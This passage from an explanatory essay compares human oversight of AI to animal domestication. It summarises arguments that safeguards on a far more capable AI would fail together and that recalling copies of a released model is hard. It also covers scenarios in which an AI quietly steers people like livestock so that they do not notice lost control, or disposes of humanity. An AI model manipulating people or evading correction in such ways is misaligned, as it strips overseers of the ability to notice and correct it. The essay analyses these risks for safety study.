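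Unlike horses, AI agents can pass on what they learn by sending each other messages, and they start with much of the knowledge people have written down. People also have an advantage, because a developer who corrects a model corrects every copy that runs the new version.

Companies can still withdraw a model and replace it, so the last condition largely holds. But copies of an AI share the same faults, so removing one copy doesn't make the rest safe, whereas a farmer can remove one dangerous cow and keep the herd. Wood adds that software running on many computers has no single off switch, and that people would resist losing services they depend on. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall every copy.

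### Safeguards that fail together

Careful handlers use more than one safeguard, such as a halter and a nose ring, in case one fails. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that safeguards on a vastly more capable AI would tend to fail together.

Rost imagines giving such an AI authority over one limited area, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty, while human institutions keep the power to suspend or replace it. A central bank is a normal example of this kind of delegation. It may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and eventually replace them, because legislators and their economists can judge whether its policy is working. If overseers couldn't follow an AI's reasoning or assess its performance, they would learn little from its explanations or answers and wouldn't know when to penalize it.

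Rost tests the arrangement against six standards and finds that it fails four for reasons that better engineering alone would not remove. Better institutions might fix two of these failures: a successful AI would tend to acquire more and more tasks, and relying on one system would make any breakdown catastrophic. The other two are harder to fix. Citizens couldn't assess the reasons for decisions beyond their understanding. Even a kind AI would also dominate them in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense because, like the owner of a well-kept horse, it could interfere in their lives at will, whether or not it ever did.

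Rost takes the standards from democratic theory and defines the AI as beyond human understanding, so the result may look predetermined. Rost answers that existing institutions pass some of the standards and fail others. This shows that the standards don't rule out everything, but the verdict on AI still depends heavily on the definition. People can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it, as when they test whether a vaccine works. Rost accepts this and suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes. Rost also leaves open whether the AI might choose to accept correction because it saw the value of human trust.

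### People as the herd

The comparison can also be reversed, with AI as the handler and people as the livestock. *Machine pastoralism*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, considers how far ahead of dogs, horses and cattle people had to be to domesticate them, and whether an AI would need the same lead over people. It argues that a smaller lead might be enough, since people have domesticated each other.

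Handlers seldom have to fight their animals, because they arrange gates and feed so that the easiest choice for the animal is the one the handler wants. An AI could perhaps manage people the same way, without threats, and people might be comfortable and notice little. This is speculation, but if it is right, a lack of conflict would be poor evidence that people were still in charge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it soon. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they consider the hope that AI would keep people as people keep horses. They point out that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, and that the remaining horses were still useful or belonged to people who loved them. They think people couldn't stay useful to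 a superintelligence, because it could find better uses for the same matter and energy, so human survival would depend on whether it cared about people.

The treatment of cattle suggests that being useful to an AI would be little comfort to people, since people keep cattle in huge numbers and kill most of them young. But the comparison with horses assumes that people already owned the land and decided which animals to breed, so it illustrates what might happen after people lost control to an AI and is not evidence that they will lose it.

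An AI that wanted to serve people could still do it badly. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants* describes imaginary people whose purpose is to serve ants. In one version, they build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when an epidemic strikes. In another, they find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm them and release them beside the colonies. People limited to actions that ants can recognise could lead an infected ant away but couldn't use an antifungal drug. The ants can't ask for medicine or forbid anteater farms, because they have no concept of either. Conitzer also imagines a council that works out what the ants would want if they understood physics, but then the ants would no longer be giving the instructions.

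Conitzer accepts that many researchers have a smaller gap in mind. If an AI were only somewhat cleverer than people, or far ahead in just a few areas, people could still follow its important decisions with help. Horses are an intermediate case. A horse can't ask for a vaccine, but in the Y-shaped maze, horses showed which of two riding postures they preferred. People could choose between an AI's proposals in much the same way, but like the horses, they could choose only from the options they were given.
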